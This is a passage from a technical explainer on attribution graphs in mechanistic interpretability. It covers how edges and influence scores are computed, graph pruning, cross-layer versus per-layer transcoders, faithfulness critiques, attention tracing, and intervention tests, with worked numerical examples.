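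$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{(c_s,\ell) \to (c_t,\ell_t)}\; e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change to the residual stream at the first location affects the stream at the second when the nonlinear parts are frozen. For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces $a_s d_s$, and for an output node, the token's unembedding vector replaces $e_t$.

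The Jacobian is a sum over paths. At each layer, information can stay where it is in the residual stream or move through an attention head. Staying multiplies the vector by the identity matrix $I$. Moving through head $h$ multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's OV map, $A^h_{ij} W_O^h W_V^h$. If $\pi_p$ is the product of the matrices along path $p$, then

$$J = \sum_p \pi_p .$$

Backpropagation sums over all these paths in one backward pass, without listing them individually. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector, stops at every MLP output, and gives all the edges into that target. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, computing a graph took from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

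### Adding up the edges into one feature

Suppose a source feature has activation 3 and writes the vector (1, 2) to the residual stream. The target is one layer later at the same token position, and its encoder vector is (0.5, 0.25). A head attends to this position with weight 0.4, and its OV map swaps the two coordinates, turning (1, 2) into (2, 1). We leave out the normalization scale. The rest of the target's input comes from a token embedding and an error node.

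| Source | Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Residual stream | 3 × (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) | 3.0 |
| Feature | Attention head | 3 × 0.4 × (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) | 1.5 |
| Embedding | All routes | | 0.8 |
| Error | All routes | | −0.3 |
| Target's pre-activation | | | 5.0 |

The graph shows a single edge of 4.5 from the source feature to the target, because an edge combines all direct routes. A reader can't see that a third of it came through a head.

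The sum is always exact, because we can split every term of the residual stream that the target reads. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error term, and each head's output is a linear function of the earlier stream, which we can split in the same way. When we have traced everything back, only vectors from embeddings, features and errors remain, and so

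$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

plus any bias terms if the transcoder has them. Ameisen and colleagues print this formula with the weights $w$ in place of the contributions $A$. In the example, that would give 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.0 instead of 5.0. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, print the correct version.

### An old formula on a linear network

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation, with the nonlinear parts frozen. The edge is therefore gradient times activation, the same score that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticized in 2018 for giving zero to units that plainly mattered. Attribution graphs apply this score to a network that is linear once those parts are frozen. On a linear function, it agrees with conductance, Shapley values and ablation as long as the baseline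 is zero.

Edges between sparse autoencoder features don't have this advantage, because they pass through the MLPs themselves. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe gradient estimates of these edges as faster than ablation but lower in quality. They describe edges between transcoder features as exact once we freeze attention and normalization. "Latent Planning Emerges with Scale" states the same condition.

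Even with exact edges, an attribution graph can give no credit to units that affect the output, as in the saturated network from the first section. Its output is $F = 2 - g$, where $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - h_1 - h_2)$, $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$. If $g$ is a feature, its incoming edges are −2 and −1, and its bias is 2. They add up exactly to its pre-activation of −1. Because this is below zero, $g$ is off and contributes nothing to $F$, so the output of 2 comes entirely from the constant. The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ again get no credit, although they keep $g$ off. By default an attribution graph contains only active features, so $g$ wouldn't appear in it.

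Making the connections linear therefore confines saturation to the features' own thresholds but does not remove it. As with single-layer transcoders, an edge predicts the effect of removing its source only while the target stays active.

### Influence, a score for whole paths

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to show, Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's influence on the output along all paths, because a node's direct edge to the output, like direct logit attribution, misses its effects through other nodes.

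They first replace every edge with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their sum:

$$\bar A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{r} |A_{r \to t}|} .$$

The inputs to each node now add up to 1. Multiplying the values along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $\bar A$ contains the paths of one step, $\bar A^2$ adds up all paths of two steps between each pair of nodes, and so on. The total is

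$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I .$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output node. If there are several output nodes, its influence is the average of its entries for them, weighted by the token probabilities.

To see what this score measures, suppose the target feature T from the worked example adds 6 to a logit. Its source feature S gets all of its activation from the embedding and also has a direct edge of −2 to the logit. The logit is then 4. Because T passes on its input unchanged, we can also follow the signed contributions through the graph. S contributes 4.5 of T's 5.0, which adds 5.4 to the logit, and its direct edge subtracts 2, so its net effect is 3.4.

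| Node | Signed effect on the logit over all paths | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature T | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| Feature S | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| Embedding | 4.36 | 0.96 |
| Error | −0.36 | 0.04 |

The signed effects of the embedding and the error add up to the logit of 4. S ranks above T in influence, although T has the larger signed effect, because taking absolute values makes both of S's routes positive. If S's direct edge were −5.4, its two routes would cancel and a small change in S wouldn't affect the logit, but S's influence would rise to 0.90.

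So although every edge is exact, the nodes are again ranked by a score. The score has some justification, because a researcher who wants to know how the model arrived at an answer may well want to see a feature that pushes in both directions, which a net effect would hide. Influence also predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the direct edge or the activation did. But an influence of 0.85 doesn't mean that a feature produced 85% of the output. The four influences in the table add up to 2.6, because the embedding, S and T lie on the same paths and each gets counted.

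This matters when researchers use influence as a measurement. "Latent Planning Emerges with Scale" tested whether Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" by planning the next noun, such as "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is". More of the influence passed through features for the planned noun when a model correctly chose "an" than when it wrongly chose "a". This difference doesn't show whether the features promoted or suppressed "an", so the researchers also changed the features' activations and measured the effect on the model's choice.

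### Pruning the graph

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalized value times the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring edges, which together account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. The thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

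They measure what is left with two scores. The completeness score is the share of all nodes' inputs that comes from features and embeddings instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the embeddings. In the small example above, the replacement score is 0.96. The completeness score is 0.98, since only T has an error among its inputs (we count the logit with a weight of 1). In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors.

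For another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", Ameisen and colleagues report the following scores.

| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the completeness score by 0.17, which seems acceptable for a graph that a person can read. The remaining edges no longer add up exactly to each feature's pre-activation, as they do in the full graph.

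### Shorter paths and fewer errors

Researchers can use the same scores to compare cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for transcoders with 10 million features, and each figure comes from a single prompt.

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length (analogy about capital cities) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score ("Examiner interviews are available via") | 0.80 | 0.78 |
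| Replacement score (same prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, and path length probably explains much of the large gap between the replacement scores. If errors supply about a fifth of the input at every step, the share that reaches the embeddings is smaller on longer paths. A rough calculation gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer graph and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer one. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match with the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37 is partly luck.

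Averages over 260 prompts show the same trend. Switching to cross-layer transcoders gave the biggest improvement, and each further increase in the number of features helped less.

Short paths are easier to read, but the model's own paths may be longer. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this. If the original model works this way, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

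Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 in a joint report from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. They found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference wasn't dramatic. They also found that a better imitation of the model doesn't always produce a better graph. Adding skip connections to per-layer transcoders reduced the reconstruction error but not the share of influence that came from errors. Fine-tuning the transcoders on the whole model's output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but didn't improve the replacement score.

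Optimizing the replacement score directly is one possible remedy, but it gave unstable and noisy results in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026).

The method can also fail on individual prompts in ways that an average doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The transcoder had presumably been trained on little text like it. Lindsey and colleagues report that errors block the important paths in many other cases.

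### How the model wrote "DAG"

The acronym graph has three main paths, one for each word whose initial is still missing. Features for "Digital" lead to features that promote a "D" in the right place, which Ameisen and colleagues label "say D_". Features for "Analytics" lead to "say _A", and "Group" has a similar path. Attention heads carry this information from the words to the end of the prompt. The letter features then activate others, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit, through attention heads alone.

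Besides knowing the initials, the model has to recognize that an acronym is needed and that the "N" is already there. The graph has features for both, with positive edges to the logit. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph can't show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

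This account describes groups of features instead of single ones. For example, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the initial "D" matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features by hand into a "supernode". They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

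The published diagram of the acronym circuit is therefore a simplified version of the exact graph. Pruning has removed most of the nodes, and a person has left out the uninteresting ones among those that remained and grouped and named the rest. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams for completeness, since they often omit parts necessary for the answer, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. Two researchers could draw different diagrams from the same edges, and they couldn't use the arithmetic to decide which was better.

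### Connections across all prompts

Cross-layer features, like single-layer ones, have connections that don't depend on the prompt, apart from the normalization scale. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections virtual weights. For the path through the residual stream alone, the virtual weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for all the layers in between, instead of with a single decoder vector as in the single-layer case.

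Many virtual weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features, computed their virtual weights to all other features, and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Many of the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, connected pairs that never were active together. This is probably because millions of features share the residual stream and interfere with one another.

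To filter out these connections, they multiply the virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st} .$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. It corrects the exact virtual weights using an average over data, which was again needed to make them useful. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the strongest connections made much more sense after this correction. But some connections with tiny virtual weights ranked near the top only because their two features were often active together. The correction also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is rarely active at the same time as it.

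### Open tools and later versions

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and can change a feature's activation to test a hypothesis. By default, it starts a graph from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already cover 95% of the probability. Hanna and colleagues also let users start from the difference between two logits, as in direct logit attribution. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can make graphs in a web browser on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the features of language models.

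People had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint report. One of them shows Gemma 2 2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas lead to features that promote "Austin", but other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin.

The library requires trained transcoders, and CLT-Forge provides open code for training cross-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2. Compressing the stored training activations reduced the disk space from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

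Other researchers have applied the same linear edges to new kinds of models and tasks. Yang and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, and added the image embeddings as starting points of the graph. In *DifFRACT*, which studies image generators, each graph ends at one feature at one position and one generation step, because there is no next token to explain. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses per-prompt graphs to study how language models store and retrieve information, and keeps the 4,096 most influential features before pruning further.

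Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has also offered graphs with nodes for attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe the new version in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The research group OpenMOSS developed it, and it so far runs on Qwen3-1.7B. It replaces the attention layers with sparse units and lists the pairs of features that cause each unit to attend to a position.

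## Does an attribution graph show how the model reached its answer?

On one prompt, the local replacement model has the same activations and logits as the original model, and the edges of its attribution graph add up exactly. But two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods, as Olah points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), and the same could be true of a model and its replacement. To conclude that an attribution graph shows how the original model reached its answer, we have to accept four premises:

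1. The transcoder features compute the MLP outputs in the same way as the MLPs.
2. Freezing the attention patterns removes nothing essential.
3. Only active features matter.
4. The edges predict what happens when we change a feature in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues don't claim these always hold. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use graphs to generate hypotheses, then test these with interventions on the original model. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model's responses to interventions match the original's.

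### How well the features imitate the MLPs

The largest transcoders had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% on the 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Haiku. The research model's replacement matched the original model's top next token in only 50% of cases. This test was hard because it left out easy tokens and a single error anywhere in the replacement model can change its top token, but the features alone still miss something that affects the model's answers.

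Replacement models match the original more closely on easier tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that a replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B chose the original's top token 98.7% of the time, but its prompts all came from a few memory tasks, so this doesn't show that transcoders have improved since the 50% result. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late MLPs kept accuracy close to the original's, but replacing every MLP for every part of the image lowered it. Graph scores are improving slowly. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best cross-layer design beat a per-layer one by 0.04 in replacement score and 0.008 in completeness score.

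Even a perfect match rate would not show that the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an attribution graph explains a substitute, as an experiment on a mouse explains the mouse rather than a human, and that matching outputs can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same output. This is a good argument against relying on the match rate, but a weaker one against Ameisen and colleagues' own criterion, because an intervention can reveal differences that don't appear in normal outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise want changes to the replacement model to have the same effects as changes to the original, and they class the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction.

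### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder's features describe what the activations contain, and any set of interpretable features that adds up to the activations is a valid description. A transcoder's features also describe how the model computes its outputs, and this description can be false even if the transcoder reproduces those outputs correctly.

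His example is a network that takes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responded to $p$ and wrote $p$ to the output:

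$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The original network does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder memorized $p$ because the training penalty rewards sparsity, and one active feature is sparser than three.

For example, with only the first three inputs, $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and no other feature active, the extra feature has activation $3 - 2 = 1$ at (1, 1, 1) and writes (1, 1, 1), which matches the network's output. If the first input falls to 0.9, the network's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 0.9 and it writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph at $p$ would show each output depending on all three inputs, although in the network each depends on only one.

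The derivatives reveal this error even at $p$, where the outputs agree. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's matrix of derivatives (its Jacobian) and the original's:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

Calculating both matrices in full would take too much compute, but comparing how they transform random vectors gives the same penalty on average. The penalty removed the memorizing feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate.

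Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a real transcoder and its MLP, which looks bad in this light. But Olah warns that a good transcoder might not match the MLP's Jacobian perfectly. If the model spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the MLP's Jacobian will contain small side effects that a clean description should omit. Nobody knows how much of the mismatch these side effects explain. Olah also describes his note as preliminary and says readers should have low confidence in its claims.

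He argues that divergence is probably limited because each transcoder has to reproduce the model's real activations after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because a feature in layer 1 can write to layer 10 without using anything computed in between.

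### Features that skip steps

This may have happened in Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example, where the cross-layer graph did not show a chain of features that the per-layer graph contained. But the researchers can't check either graph against a known circuit.

Lange and colleagues got around this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) by building a model whose circuit they chose themselves. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. True is +1 and false is −1. The first layer has four neurons:

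$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

They trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned the two steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features that also wrote the second layer's output, and no second-layer feature was ever active. The cross-layer transcoder's graph would show $i$ coming straight from the inputs.

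An intervention shows why this is wrong. If $a$ and $d$ are true and $b$ and $c$ are false, then $e = h = 1$ and $i = 1$. Erasing $e$ before the second layer reads it reduces $i$ to 0 in the model. In the cross-layer transcoder's version, $i$ would stay at 1 because it doesn't depend on $e$.

Readers of the LessWrong version asked whether this matters if the outputs are right. One suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1, because he cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that the test would be useful but replied that two multiplication procedures can differ even if they give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The erasure example supports Lange because it involves an intervention rather than an unusual input.

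The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately. One commenter tried a similar change on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how features were spread over the layers.

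Their evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a per-layer transcoder trained the same way had a similar number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all direct contributions to the top logit came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but from all layers of the per-layer transcoder. Both results fit the shortcut hypothesis, but they also fit the intended use of cross-layer features, which is to replace long chains of repeated features with a single early one.

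Lange and colleagues also studied how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorized the licence. The effect of suppressing the general features is good evidence that they matter. But the two transcoders came from different groups, so the difference between the graphs may not be due to the cross-layer design, and Lange and colleagues accept that the per-layer transcoder could be the misleading one.

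### Lookup tables, labels and levels of detail

Transcoders can also break one general computation into many special cases. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. They also describe an attribution graph as an execution trace. It can show how the model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

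Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. A description that replaces a smooth curve with many separate features may be accurate but needlessly long, which makes the model harder to understand. It is unfaithful if those features respond to interventions differently from the curve.

Features can be too specific even for simple tasks. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features less general. People also have to name the features, and they can get the names wrong. The researchers labeled the feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for sums ending in 5 when they looked only at example texts. They found the error by testing the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but they couldn't test every possible input for a feature about something like harmful requests.

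### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are "essentially useless" on many prompts, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and so don't show why a head attended where it did.

For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier name to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, but they only show that the model copied the name and leave out the more interesting step of how it found the name. On this prompt, the graph explains less than an older method did in small models. Researchers had used that method to explain this behaviour, called induction, by attention heads that attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

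Another example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph shows features at option B promoting the answer "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step affected the answer by directing attention to option B, and the graph doesn't explain where attention goes.

The usual intervention experiments don't reveal this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns when they change features in the original model. The results can therefore match the graph perfectly even when both leave out the decisive step.

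### Tracing the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, try to fill this gap with QK attributions, named after a head's queries and keys. Like Ge and colleagues, they split the attention score into pairs of features. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends and $x_k$ the stream at the position it attends to, the score before the softmax is

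$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases or errors},$$

where $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and decoder vector of a feature at the first position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the second. The terms add up exactly to the score.

To use these scores in a graph, Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads carried each edge. An edge between distant layers combines many routes. With 12 heads per layer and a residual connection that bypasses them, information can cross three layers in $13^3 = 2{,}197$ ways, even before we count token positions. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer, so they can list each head's contribution.

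For Aunt Sally, the method shows two stages. At the first "Sally", heads attend to "Aunt" because a first-name feature interacts with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads copy over the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention computation, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

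For the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to option B because of a "correct answer" feature there. Kamath and colleagues had guessed this but couldn't confirm it from the old graphs.

The method also found an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Changing the colour feature from yellow to red in the heads' attention calculation turned the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

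These results answer much of the objection, but Kamath and colleagues leave several problems open. The first is that a position's attention weight depends on the scores of all positions, because the softmax normalizes across them. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 1, so the first gets 88% of the attention. A pair of features that adds 2 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, while a pair that adds 2 only to the second score reduces the first position's share to 50%. Explaining an attention pattern therefore requires comparing positions, and the researchers still have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

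Error nodes can also obscure how the model reached its answer. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how Haiku computed the "correct answer" feature at the token "1945" because these nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

The method's edges are also no longer linear, which was part of what made attribution graphs attractive. They connect sparse autoencoder features through the original, nonlinear MLPs, so they may hold only very close to the given prompt. Kamath and colleagues considered two ways to avoid this, replacing the attention layers or adding features at their outputs, but both accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. For now, they can explain attention only by going back to gradient estimates for the MLPs.

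Other researchers have tried simplifying attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced the attention layers of a two-layer transformer with sparse units and its MLPs with transcoders. This recovered an induction circuit, but the model was too weak to show much else. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that it used fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions on average. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

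### Features that stay off

A network can give an answer because a feature is inactive, as in the saturated network $F = 2 - z$, where the feature $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - h_1 - h_2)$ is off. The table follows the edges from $h_1$ and $h_2$ through $z$ to the output, first with the activations halved, so that $z$ is active, and then with the original activations. The last column adds the constant 2 in $F$ to the effect of $z$'s bias.

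| $(h_1, h_2)$ | $z$ | $F$ | Credit to $h_1$ | Credit to $h_2$ | Credit to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On the first input, both units receive credit in the graph, and their credits correctly predict the effect of removing either unit or both. On the second input, the activations are doubled and the output is higher, but neither unit receives any credit.

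Haiku contains a circuit of this kind, in which features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. When Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so a standard graph leaves out part of the reason the model answers at all. To explain why the model sometimes invents facts, researchers need to know what switched those features off.

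A researcher who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and see which edges keep it inactive. But it is hard to choose the right feature among tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and keeping features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works if the researcher already knows which prompts to compare.

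They also suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the saturated network, removing $h_1$ would activate $z$, so the search would find it. But if both units were at 2, either would be enough to keep $z$ off, so the search would miss it by removing only one unit at a time. Lindsey and colleagues still list the search for important suppressive edges as an open question.

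### Do the edges predict interventions?

If we freeze the attention patterns, an experiment on a direct edge is almost certain to confirm it, because the edge measures a fixed linear effect of one feature on another and the experiment reproduces that effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is whether effects carry on to later features as predicted. If feature A activates B, and B activates C, then suppressing A will reduce B nearly automatically, but it might not reduce C.

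To test this on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in the later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect each other. However, the test ignores signs, because influence is calculated from absolute values. If the graph showed one feature activating another when it actually inhibited it, the test would still count that as a success.

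In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models' whole internal states. They made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, again with frozen attention, and measured how the activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the difference in direction, since two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever their lengths.

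The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the size of the shifts became far less accurate than their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause, because it can't rescale the residual stream when a change makes it longer. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly less accurate about the direction of the shifts and much less accurate about their size. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer ones overall. They had a lower squared error after one layer, but the errors of the largest ones built up slightly faster. An edge to a nearby layer is therefore better evidence about the original model than a long chain of edges, and better reconstruction does not by itself make the replacement model more faithful.

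*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports a less favourable result for single features. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, most cross-layer features had no effect on the output when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which also makes it hard to test the edges one by one.

For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of similar features. They also reverse the features' activations instead of setting them to zero, and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. In the acronym example, reversing the single "say _A" feature barely changed the output, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to see an effect. These choices make it easier to confirm a hypothesis, and the researchers call this validation "very coarse".

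In their addition experiment, Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two kinds of path but didn't predict the exact answer in the second test.

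*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* more directly tested an effect that passes through intermediate features. In its graphs for Qwen-3 models, features for a planned word such as "accountant" activate features for "a" or "an", which then promote the article. Setting the planning features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five made failing models more likely to choose it. Multiplying random features didn't help. When the researchers froze all the other features, the effects became much weaker, as expected if the planning features work largely through the "a" and "an" features. The interventions had little effect on prompts where the right article was "a", the models' default.

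Several groups have rebuilt the method and, according to Lindsey and colleagues, reproduced many of the original findings on open models. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, Hanna and Mueller found features that mark the ends of clauses. The model uses these features to interpret "Because the suspect changed the file", where the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Altering the features changed how the model continued the sentence. Other findings are harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues can't yet say whether the models combine these rough rules or the transcoders have split a single rhyming feature into several.

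## Approximate scores still in use, and circuits built from neurons

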